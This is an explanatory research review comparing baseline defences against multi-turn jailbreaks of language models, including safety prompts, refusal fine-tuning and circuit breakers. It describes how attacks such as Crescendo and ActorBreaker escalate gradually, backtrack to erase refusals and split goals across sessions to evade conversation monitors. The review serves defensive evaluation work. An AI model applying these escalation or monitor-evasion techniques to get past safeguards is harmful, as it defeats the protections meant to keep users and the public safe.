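# Baseline defences against multi-turn jailbreaks and how to compare them fairly

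## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and what is a baseline defence for?

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as those for working malware or help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what it would normally decline. Many jailbreaks fit into one message, but a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the harmful request over several messages in a conversation, so that no single message has to look harmful. In *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct methods in a literature search that ended in August 2026.

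A baseline defence is a simple, known defence that researchers compare new defences against. Examples include a safety instruction, some extra training, a filter and a monitor.

### The formal definition

The target model is the language model under attack, with or without a defence around it. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn t as

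rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the target model, qₜ the user's message, rₜ the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ the history, meaning every earlier message and reply. The new pair then joins the history. So the model answers the fourth message in the light of three earlier exchanges, its own words included.

Li and colleagues add a judge to define success. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer fulfils the harmful goal. The attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a fixed threshold within the permitted number of turns, even if all earlier replies were harmless. In the simplest case the judge scores the latest reply, but the definition also covers an answer that the attacker pieces together from several replies, none of which contains all of it.

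A four-turn example shows how this affects a defence. Let G be a text that the target model refuses to write when a user asks for it directly.

| Turn | What the user's message does | Read alone | Read with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the general subject to which G belongs | Ordinary question | Ordinary question |
| 2 | Asks about one aspect of the first reply | Ordinary follow-up | The subject narrows |
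| 3 | Asks for more detail on part of the second reply | Vague without its context | The conversation approaches G |
| 4 | Asks for a finished version of what came before | Names nothing forbidden | Amounts to a request for G |

A filter that checks user messages one at a time would find nothing to flag in this conversation. A filter on replies could flag only the reply at turn 4. Only a monitor that reads the whole conversation could have flagged it at turn 3, and it would still have had to distinguish the conversation from a student's.

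Li and colleagues tested whether such attacks work only because they give the attacker more tries. Using the same set of harmful requests on four target models, they compared asking directly, repeating the refused request with small changes of wording, and building up to it gradually from safe topics. On GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the direct request succeeded for 12% of goals, repetition for 18% and the gradual build-up for 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. Repetition and the build-up produced conversations of comparable length, so length alone does not explain the gap between them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because repetition also fills the history with refusals, which may make the next refusal more likely.

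A further experiment fixed the number of turns and varied only how the sensitivity of the preparatory questions changed. On Llama-3, questions that grew steadily more sensitive achieved 82% of goals, compared with 46% for questions that stayed mild. On the older Vicuna-7b, both achieved 96%. Escalation therefore matters most on models that already resist attacks, which are also the models where a defence can help.

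### The attacks behind the results

Most published results on multi-turn defences come from tests against a handful of attacks. These attacks differ in how much is planned before the conversation starts and in how they use the model's replies. The descriptions of the five automated attacks follow Zhang and colleagues' implementations.

- Crescendo keeps to one general scheme, writes each message during the conversation from the replies so far, and rewords a message that the target model refuses.
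- Chain of Attack prepares several sequences of messages in advance, picks one, and measures after each reply how close the conversation has come to the goal before it advances, retries or steps back.
- ActorBreaker plans a sequence around a person or thing connected with the goal, adjusts messages after refusals, and starts again from a different connection if the sequence fails.
- Foot-in-the-Door prepares a ladder of increasingly direct requests and, after a refusal, either inserts an intermediate step or tries to bring the previous reply into line.
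- X-Teaming uses several cooperating language models to draft many plans beforehand, then writes the messages live and revises them according to a score for each reply.
- Human red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, plan and react by their own judgement and can pursue several branches of a conversation.

All of these attacks react to the target model's replies. This matters for testing because a defence that changes one reply also changes the messages that follow. In many of the automated attacks, a scoring model guides the attacker during the conversation. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits this dependence by rewriting the target model's replies, without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's scoring model scores the attack's progress incorrectly. That scoring model has a different role from the judge that produces the published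 result, even when an experimenter uses the same model for both.

### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as a success. The goals mostly come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with a standard scoring procedure. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it because earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made their results impossible to compare. Under older scoring methods, the number of tokens (word fragments) that the target model generated could change the ASR by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes that number at 512.

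Their formula for one harmful behaviour y is

ASR = (1/n) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the xᵢ are n attempts to elicit the behaviour, f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer, and the classifier c returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a share of attempts. Zhang and colleagues, in common with the multi-turn work they build on, report a share of behaviours instead. An attack that tries five times for one goal and succeeds once scores 20% on the former count and 100% on the latter. The attack budget, meaning the turns, retries and restarts that the attacker may spend per goal, thus enters the result directly.

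The HarmBench judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. It counts an answer as a success if the target model carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, so code that does not run can still qualify. This is meant to separate a model's willingness from its competence. Mazeika and colleagues also tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, and found that several commonly used judges handled them poorly. *StructTransform* (2025), a study of single-message attacks, offers some outside support for the HarmBench judge, reporting significant agreement between it and two people who reviewed 100 randomly chosen outputs. However, multi-turn studies often use other judges, which can give widely different verdicts on the same conversations.

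HarmBench contains 510 behaviours: 200 standard ones, which are plain self-contained requests, 100 that come with a passage of context, 100 about copyrighted text and 110 that include an image. Researchers may tune their methods on a validation set but not on the test set. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that 41 of the standard behaviours are in the validation set and 159 are in the test set. Multi-turn studies usually measure ASR on those 159, so each behaviour accounts for about 0.6 percentage points.

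The subset's compilers removed requests that many people might make for good reasons, so a successful attack is hard to dismiss as harmless. But the subset leaves out the contextual behaviours, on which Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher success rates than on the standard ones. In a small check, one author could find none of 20 contextual answers within ten minutes on Google, but found half of those from AdvBench, an older collection on which the standard behaviours are partly modelled. A good result on the subset's 159 behaviours is therefore weak evidence of performance on the requests where a language model would help an attacker most.

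### Where a defence can sit

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks in general, sort defences by the stage at which they act. With a place added for monitors of the whole conversation, the map for multi-turn attacks looks like this:

| Position | Typical baseline | What it can observe | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System-prompt guard: a safety instruction placed before the user's messages | Everything the target model reads, history included | Control of the system prompt |
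| Weights | Refusal fine-tuning: further training on examples of declining | The same text | Access to the model's parameters |
| Input | Filter on the user's message | The latest message, before any reply exists | The text of the message |
| Output | Filter on the reply | The finished reply, often with the message that prompted it | The text of the reply |
| Whole session | Conversation monitor | All messages and replies in the dialogue | A stored history |

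Xu and colleagues also list a position inside the generation process, where a defence monitors the model's internal state or steers its choice of words. This requires the same deep access as fine-tuning, so a company that rents a model through an interface can't use it. Filters need only the model's input and output text. They are commonly built with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe.

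By the formula above, the target model always receives the entire history, so the defences in the first two rows of the table, a system-prompt guard and refusal fine-tuning, already operate on the whole conversation. If they fail against a gradual attack, the cause cannot be missing information, since the model received the evidence and still did not decline. A filter that checks one message at a time, however, may fail because it never received the evidence. In that case, a better classifier in the same position would not help.

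Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of observation for safety mechanisms. A turn-level mechanism inspects the current message, the reply or their immediate surroundings. A session-level mechanism inspects the full history of one conversation. A cross-session mechanism can link several conversations, or several branches of one. The four-turn example above requires session-level observation. Some attackers divide the goal among separate conversations, each harmless on its own, and combine the answers elsewhere. Even a good monitor of any single conversation then has too little information to detect the attack.

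An attacker can also backtrack, removing a refused turn from the conversation and trying again from an earlier point, so that the surviving transcript contains no refusals. Whether a monitor has access to the discarded attempts depends on what the operator stores and links. Li and colleagues base their conclusions about branching and split conversations on an analysis of how the attacks work. They ran experiments only on attacks that follow a single conversation, because they found no suitable code for controlled tests of the others.

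They also keep the deployed monitor separate from the judge. The experimenter gives the judge the harmful goal, but the monitor has to infer from the conversation whether there is one. Most of the conversations it monitors come from harmless users.

### What a baseline does in an experiment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack achieves 80% of its goals on an undefended model, 30% against a new defence, and 33% when the only defence is two sentences in the system prompt. The new defence beats no defence by 50 points but beats the simplest plausible alternative by only three, and a developer would want to know what they would have to give up for those three points. An experiment needs both comparisons. It also needs a measure of harm to ordinary users, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

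An attack's success rate against a defended model is hard to interpret without the rate for the same model undefended. Zhang and colleagues tested a strong attack, assembled from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, against Backtranslation, a defence that reconstructs the likely request from the model's reply and checks whether the model would refuse that request. The attack still reached 79.1% of its goals on Llama-3-70B and 86.2% on GPT-4o. In their separate results for the undefended models, the figures are 88.7% and 84.3%. The defence therefore appears to have lowered the success rate on Llama-3-70B by about ten points. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on about three more of the 159 behaviours with the defence than without it, which is best read as no effect. These differences are approximate because the settings of the two experiments may differ in detail.

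Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice of testing simple defences to language model research in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They took it from research on image recognition, where attackers had broken one detection method after another, and said they were not trying to invent anything new. Their baselines were filtering out improbable text, rewording the user's prompt or splitting it into different tokens, and training on examples of attacks. They also proposed limiting the number of times an attacker may run the model, an early form of the attack budget.

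Their tests used a different kind of attack, in which an optimiser appends a string of 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. The filter measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and blocked any prompt above a threshold. At most 1% of the attack prompts got past it. The plain version of the filter also wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and a version that checked the text in short windows wrongly flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to discard, and suggested that flagged prompts could get a further check instead.

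Their threshold limits what the result shows about multi-turn attacks. They set it at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench, so every one of those requests passed by design. The filter detects strange text rather than harm, and the messages of a multi-turn jailbreak are fluent sentences, so there is little reason to expect it to stop them. Rewording a prompt can break a string that depends on its exact tokens, but it is meant to preserve the meaning, which a gradual conversation relies on. Outperforming a perplexity filter is therefore very weak evidence that a new multi-turn defence works.

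## How much protection does a safety instruction in the system prompt give?

A safety instruction in the system prompt is easy to add and, unlike a perplexity filter, addresses the meaning of a request. It has worked best against single-message attacks, where one such instruction cut the attack success rate (ASR) on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. In the few tests that cover multi-turn attacks, the benefit depends heavily on the target model.

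### The main forms

The simplest safety instruction is a statement of policy. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses one as a baseline. The instruction describes the assistant as responsible and tells it to answer harmful, illegal or unethical requests with a refusal or a safe alternative.

The self-reminder, which Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders* (2023), places a short instruction to respond responsibly before the user's message and repeats it afterwards. In the version that *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024) prints, only the first instruction is in the system prompt, so the self-reminder is only partly a system-prompt defence.

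Goal prioritisation adds a rule that safety comes before helpfulness when the two conflict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that training gives models both goals without settling which comes first. In their view, a self-reminder stresses safety without ranking it against helpfulness. Their prompt states the rule and gives two examples: a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. It also asks the model to write a short analysis, which the developer can hide from the user, of whether answering would break the rule.

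In-context refusal demonstrations rely on examples alone. The developer places harmful requests and refusals in the model's context, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

A developer can also attach any of these texts to every user message as a per-turn reminder, instead of stating it once at the start.

### How an instruction changes the reply

With the system prompt S written out separately, the earlier formula for the model's reply becomes

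rₜ = M(qₜ | S, Hₜ₋₁)

A safety instruction changes only the system prompt. It leaves the model's parameters the same and adds no separate component to label the conversation as safe or unsafe. It can therefore change how the model treats requests the model recognises as harmful, but it doesn't add a way to detect those the model fails to recognise. If the last message of a gradual attack asks only for "a finished version", the model still has to connect those words with the earlier turns.

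Goal prioritisation comes closest to adding a check, because the model writes its analysis before it answers. However, the same model writes both the analysis and the answer, with the attacker's conversation already in its context.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how much each component contributes, using 1,000 single-message tests that combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. On ChatGPT, the ASR was 3.6% with the full prompt, 10.8% without the two examples, 10.5% without the written analysis, and 28.1% with a self-reminder instead. Each reduced version therefore kept most of the full prompt's advantage over the self-reminder. This fits their account of conflicting goals, but they did not remove both components at once, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown.

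The benefit also grew with the target model's ability to follow instructions. Goal prioritisation cut the ASR from 57.8% to 35.0% on Vicuna-7B, and from 68.2% to 19.2% on the larger Vicuna-33B. It also cut the ASR from 22.2% to 3.6% on Llama2-7B-Chat, a small model with more safety training, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit. A short instruction appears to work best on a model that already refuses often.

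### Does the instruction fade as the conversation grows?

A safety instruction in the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. If the instruction is 87 tokens long and the model has written ten replies of 512 tokens each, the instruction is about 1.7% as long as those replies. Its influence doesn't necessarily shrink with its share of the text, although many people infer that it must.

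Xu and colleagues offer a related conjecture that a long dialogue may fall outside the conditions in which the model learned to refuse, because most safety training uses short exchanges. They were explaining safety behaviour in general and did not measure whether a system prompt becomes less effective over successive turns.

The published Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), comes closest to measuring whether a safety instruction fades as a conversation gets longer. With a guard in place, they raised the limits on turns and backtracks from 10 to 20, and the attack did better. On one task it succeeded against the self-reminder only with the higher limits. This is weak evidence of fading, because higher limits give the attacker more attempts as well as a longer conversation. They also wrapped the guard around every user message, so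 it was never far from the latest request.

A direct test of fading would keep the guard and the final request fixed, vary the number of harmless turns before that request, and compare an instruction given once with the same instruction repeated. It would also need to keep the content of the earlier turns constant, because Li and colleagues found that escalation raises the ASR even when the number of turns stays the same. Neither Xu and colleagues nor the Crescendo paper ran such a test, so fading remains a reasonable guess about why guards fail, and the case for repeating a reminder at every turn depends on that guess.

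### Tests against multi-turn attacks

The Crescendo paper tests both the self-reminder and goal prioritisation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan ran the attack on GPT-4 ten times for each of 15 tasks. Both guards lowered the ASR on some tasks, mainly those that were already difficult for the attack, but made no significant difference on others, including election and climate misinformation. The paper presents these results only as a chart of individual tasks and gives no average, so it does not support a single figure for how much either guard helps.

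Xu and colleagues provide clearer numbers for the self-reminder. They used ActorBreaker, capped at 20 turns, on the 200 standard HarmBench goals, and reported the relative reduction

ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the ASR without the defence and α_d the ASR with it. The reduction was 15% on Mistral-7B and 62% on Llama-3-8B. Their separate results for the undefended models give ASRs of 76% and 68%. The Llama figures from the two experiments do not fit together exactly, so it is safer to leave these results as relative reductions than to calculate an ASR with the defence.

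They class only one of their 13 attacks, ActorBreaker, as multi-round. On Llama-3-8B, the self-reminder helped least against ActorBreaker, with reductions of 78% to 100% against the other twelve. On Mistral-7B, it did even worse against several single-message attacks than against ActorBreaker, and had no effect on two of them. One multi-turn attack on two small models can't establish a general rule, but the Llama result is a good reason not to assume that single-message figures apply to conversations.

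A more recent test suggests that the choice of instruction also matters. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) applies several defences to a multi-turn attack called SLIP, with goals from AdvBench. The average ASR was 82.6% with refusal demonstrations and 56.8% with goal prioritisation. Results with goal prioritisation varied widely by model, with an ASR of 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.6% on GPT-5.1 and over 85% on GPT-4o. All these rates were measured with the defence in place, so we can use them to rank the two prompts but not to tell how much either one reduced ASR. The low rates on the newer models may partly reflect those models' own resistance.

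Few other tests measure this baseline on its own. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues), for example, tests a multi-turn guardrail, a method that rewrites replies, and Backtranslation, but no system-prompt guard. The tests that do measure the baseline include no models released after 2025.

### What it costs

*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares three of the guards on two small models. It measures over-refusal on the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and counts partial refusals as refusals. It averages ASR over nine attacks, most of them single-message.

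| Guard | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5-4B | Total tokens per query, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 298 |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% | 321 |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.2% | 17.6% | 7.2% | 1,035 |
| Refusal demonstrations | 20.2% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 506 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the self-reminder and goal prioritisation gave nearly the same protection. The self-reminder refused more harmless prompts, while goal prioritisation used over three times as many tokens. On Qwen3.5-4B, goal prioritisation refused more harmless prompts. A developer would therefore have to measure over-refusal on their own model, preferably on whole conversations too, because XSTest contains only single prompts and so doesn't cover cases such as a student whose harmless questions become steadily more specific.

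Tests on ordinary tasks can miss over-refusal. Xu and colleagues found that the self-reminder caused little or no loss of accuracy on maths and logic problems, but few such problems look dangerous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared models' answers to 80 general questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Goal prioritisation lowered ChatGPT's win rate from 96.3% to 87.5% and Vicuna-7B's from 72.5% to 50.0%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to shorter answers, especially from the smaller models.

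The token cost of a self-reminder is small in a single exchange. Xu and colleagues' table gives 87 extra tokens, although their text puts the figure below 50 per round. Repetition changes the sum. If a reminder of k tokens appears once in the system prompt, the model processes kT extra tokens over T turns. If the developer attaches it to every message and keeps every copy in the history, the total is

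k(1 + 2 + … + T) = kT(T + 1)/2

Over ten turns, 87 tokens of text add up to 4,785 tokens instead of 870. Goal prioritisation uses more tokens because the model also writes its analysis at each turn. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan had to abandon a 30-turn test partly because this text and the extra rounds would not fit within GPT-4's 32,000-token limit.

### The untuned-prompt fault

A system-prompt guard is easy to set up badly. Researchers may spend months tuning a new defence, then use a few sentences copied from an older paper as the baseline. The difference in performance then reflects both the merit of the new method and the extra effort spent on it.

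Defences that consist only of prompt text can differ widely in how much they protect. On ChatGPT, the attack success rate (ASR) was 28.1% with the self-reminder and 3.6% with goal prioritisation. A new defence with an ASR of 15% on the same test would look much better than the self-reminder but much worse than goal prioritisation.

Published self-reminder baselines also differ from one another. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a self-reminder on diffusion language models, which generate text by a different process from ChatGPT, but it keeps the instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT. The paper states that its baselines follow their released settings and that nobody tuned them on the test attacks. That is a sound precaution, but it still allows adapting the prompt on other data. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* gives identical templates for the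 self-reminder and the plain policy instruction. However, its description of the self-reminder adds a step in which the model comments on its previous response and carries the comment forward, which is a different defence from a fixed reminder. The Crescendo paper uses another closing text, a question about whether the response respected accuracy, privacy and non-harm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested seven versions of their goal-prioritisation prompt, changing the examples or rephrasing the instruction. The ASR averaged 4.5% on ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 22.5% on Vicuna-13B, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so small changes mattered more on the weaker model. But they tested only one wording of the baseline, the self-reminder, so we don't know how well it could perform with the best wording.

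*Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) describes a careful way to improve a system prompt. A language model compares a jailbreak that succeeded with a similar one that failed, identifies the difference and writes a new instruction for the system prompt. Researchers could refine a plain safety instruction in the same way before using it as a baseline.

A fair version would fix three things before the final test:

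- **The exact text.** Researchers should publish every word of the guard, including any examples, and make sure that it names the right model or none.
- **The placement.** They should state whether the text stands in the system prompt, around the latest message or around every message, and whether earlier copies and written analyses remain in the history.
- **The tuning effort.** If they try 20 settings of the new defence, they should try 20 wordings of the instruction, using the same development attacks and harmless conversations, all separate from the test data. HarmBench's validation set could supply the harmful goals.

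The wording chosen from the 20 must also meet the same over-refusal limit as the new defence. Otherwise, the wording with the lowest ASR may just be the one that makes the model refuse most.

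## What does training a model to refuse achieve over many turns?

Refusal fine-tuning on multi-turn dialogues can more than halve the success rate of the attack that produced those dialogues. On Llama-3-8B, it cut ActorBreaker's attack success rate (ASR) from 78% to 32%. Its effect on other multi-turn attacks ranges from a large reduction to none, and few published tests measure it. Circuit breakers, which change how a model represents harmful text internally, are usually the stronger baseline, but they too work far better against single-message attacks than against some gradual multi-turn ones.

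### How refusal fine-tuning works

Each training example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal y. The model assigns a probability to every token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

which falls as the model finds the refusal more likely. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies the right answer and the model learns to imitate it.

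Training a model to refuse mostly changes how its reply opens, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun. In an invented example, a refusal has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss is about 1.77, and the first token accounts for 91% of it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, note that other researchers have called refusal training "shallow" and "only a few tokens deep".

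A model that saw only refusals during this training might start to refuse everything. Trainers therefore mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, using the same loss. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ActorBreaker, used two harmless examples for every refusal example. The harmless examples probably limit over-refusal best when they resemble requests the model might wrongly refuse, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, rather than recipes or homework questions.

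The developer does most of the work before the model is deployed. Xu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning adds very little overhead to each reply, but that every model needs its own training run and suitable data.

### Why training on single requests may not transfer

In single-request training, x is one message with no history. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the model has to refuse the message qₜ after reading the history Hₜ₋₁, which contains its own helpful replies. Single-request training has no such examples, so the model has to generalise from openly harmful requests to a message that may just ask for a finished version.

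In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless replies by the model's internal activations, using 4,800 single-turn exchanges, half of them harmful. The probes correctly classified more than 99% of the tokens in unseen examples. The researchers then applied the probes to the final, harmful replies of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each reply the same while varying how many of the preceding turns the model read.

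When Bullwinkel and colleagues restored more of the conversation, the probes tended to label fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the first earlier turn. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful text, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again. So the model seems to represent the same words as less harmful when a gradual conversation leads up to them.

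The division into turns mattered little, since pasting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly identical results. This suggests that single-request training data lack context that builds up gradually, and that the number of messages matters less.

The evidence is thin, however. All five conversations were successful attacks, so they can't show whether the probes respond differently to failed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also be responding to some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the probes' training examples.

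### Training on whole dialogues

The obvious remedy is to include the conversation history in the training examples. Ren and colleagues did this with a dataset now called SafeMTData. They took 600 harmful instructions, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and used ActorBreaker to attack a DeepSeek model with them. In each successful attack, they kept the dialogue up to the first reply that a judge found harmful and replaced that reply with a refusal. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these dialogues and harmless data.

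| Safety examples used | ActorBreaker ASR | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation, out of 10 (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77.9% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5% | 66.8% | 55.5% | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3% | 66.9% | 52.4% | 6.0 |

Most of the protection came from the first 500 examples. The other 1,180 lowered the ASR by only two more points, while the coding score fell by another three and the maths score by two. Ren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But without a run on the harmless data alone, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the refusals. These four tests also don't measure over-refusal.

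*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used its own attack to build a much larger dataset, XGuard-Train. The dataset covers 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 categories, with two to five attack plans for each, and contains 30,695 conversations averaging about five turns. Where the attack succeeded, a language model replaced the harmful answer to the last message with a refusal that explained the problem and fitted the conversation.

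The two datasets place the refusal by different rules. In the four-turn example from the first section, suppose the reply at turn 3 contains some harmful detail and the reply at turn 4 contains the whole forbidden text. Ren and colleagues' rule would put the refusal at turn 3 if the judge counted that reply as harmful. X-Teaming ends an attack when a reply receives the top score of 5, so in XGuard-Train the refusal would come at turn 4, and the partly harmful reply could remain in the conversation history.

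An early refusal gives the attacker less information, but it may also teach the model to refuse questions that many harmless users ask. A late refusal is easier to justify from the text, though by then the attacker may have most of what they want. Trainers also have to decide which replies count towards the loss. If the earlier replies count, the same training run teaches the model to answer the preparatory questions and refuse the last one. Neither paper compares refusal positions on the same dialogues, so the best position is an open question.

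### When the training and the test use the same attack

Ren and colleagues trained on ActorBreaker dialogues and tested against ActorBreaker. A model can do well on such a test by learning the attack's patterns, such as approaching a goal through a related person or thing, without getting better at recognising harmful goals in general. Testing against a held-out attack, one that contributed nothing to the training data, helps to distinguish general improvement from learning one attack's patterns.

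Rahman and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on general instruction data alone, and two others on the same kind of data plus either SafeMTData or XGuard-Train. They tested all three against X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which they call by its earlier name, ActorAttack.

| Training data | ActorBreaker ASR | X-Teaming ASR | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
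|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 21.4% | 79.2% | 70% | 74% |
| With SafeMTData, from ActorBreaker | 8.8% | 77.4% | 33% | 73% |
| With XGuard-Train, from X-Teaming | 18.2% | 40.9% | 63% | 74% |

Each dataset helped mainly against the attack that produced it. Training on SafeMTData reduced ActorBreaker's attack success rate by 59% in relative terms and X-Teaming's by 2%. Training on XGuard-Train reduced X-Teaming's by 48% and ActorBreaker's by 15%. SafeMTData also cut the model's maths score by more than half, while XGuard-Train lowered it by seven points.

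Some protection did carry over on Llama-3.1-8B, where training on XGuard-Train lowered ActorBreaker's ASR from 44.0% to 18.9% and training on SafeMTData lowered it to 8.9%. General knowledge and maths scores barely changed with either dataset.

The X-Teaming results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to use. Rahman and colleagues' table gives an ASR of 93.7% with SafeMTData and 52.2% with XGuard-Train, but their text gives 49.1% and 22.6%. The table's figures also come from a larger attack budget than the 80.5% for general data alone, so they can't be fairly compared with it. In both the table and the text, X-Teaming succeeds less often with XGuard-Train than with SafeMTData, but XGuard-Train itself came from X-Teaming.

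A separate test in the same paper used a third attack, Crescendo. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 12.0% after training on SafeMTData, compared with 60.0% before. This is the best evidence that training on dialogues from one attack can protect against another. However, the 60.0% rate matches the one in Ren and colleagues' paper, so the rates before and after training may come from different set-ups.

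X-Teaming, however, reached 91.8% of its goals on the fine-tuned model and 85.5% on the original. Rahman and colleagues had chosen X-Teaming's settings by testing on this same fine-tuned model, which gave the attack an advantage. That advantage can't fully explain the result, because fine-tuning on SafeMTData also gave almost no protection against X-Teaming on Qwen, which they had not used to choose the settings.

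Training and test attacks can overlap in their goals, their method and the model that writes the attacker's messages. Both teams took their training goals from outside HarmBench, which reduces the overlap in goals. Ren and colleagues also used different language models to write the training and test attacks, whereas Rahman and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B for both. Some of XGuard-Train's benefit against X-Teaming could therefore come from training on that model's phrasing.

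A stricter experiment would train the model on dialogues from all but one of several attacks, test it on the remaining attack, and repeat this with a different attack held out each time. It would also need harmless dialogues that become more specific in the same way as the attacks. If every training dialogue that becomes more specific ends in a refusal, the model can lower its ASR by refusing whenever a conversation does so, and testing on a held-out attack would not reveal this.

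### How circuit breakers work

Refusal fine-tuning teaches the model what to write after a harmful request, while circuit breakers interfere with the harmful reply itself. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the circuit-breaker method, which uses a frozen copy of the original model and two sets of examples.

The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful replies. For each reply, let h be the frozen model's internal representation, a long list of numbers computed at a chosen layer, and h′ the representation in the model under training. The loss on these examples is

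ReLU(cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss is zero once the new representation is at right angles to the old one. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text in the usual way, and it often produces gibberish.

The retain set contains behaviour that the developer wants to keep, and a separate loss holds the model's representations of these examples close to the originals. Zou, Phan and colleagues found that leaving refusals out of this set made the model more robust but less capable, and that the mix of training data influenced which harmful inputs triggered the breaker. A researcher who uses circuit breakers as a baseline should therefore report the training data as well as the method.

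In principle, this approach suits multi-turn attacks, because the last reply is harmful even if the conversation began innocently. But the model's internal representation of that reply also depends on the earlier turns. In the five Crescendo conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the circuit-breaker model represented the final reply much like harmless text, which would explain why the circuit breaker did not trigger.

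Their attack results fit this account. They ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten harmful goals, planning 20 attempts per goal with up to ten turns and ten backtracks each. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers. Zou, Phan and colleagues had reported an average ASR of 3.8% against a range of single-message attacks that the training had not covered. The effect varied by goal. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, but on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. That rise could easily be chance, given so few attempts per goal.

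Circuit breakers did much better against ActorBreaker. Ren and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Defence | Training data | ActorBreaker ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 78.0% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Multi-turn | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers | Single-turn | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers | Multi-turn | 16.5% |

Circuit breakers trained on single-turn data did slightly better than refusal fine-tuning trained on ActorBreaker dialogues. This is the main reason to treat them as the stronger reference point among defences that change a model's weights. Multi-turn data improved circuit breakers further, but this gain has the same overlap problem because the dialogues came from the attack used in the test. The comparison also leaves out refusal fine-tuning on single requests, so we can't tell how much the multi-turn data helped that method.

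Even the single-message results need some caution. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% ASR from altering the numerical representation of the model's input. An ordinary chat user can't do this, but Zou, Phan and colleagues had claimed high robustness against this type of attack.

### The 2024 human red-teaming study

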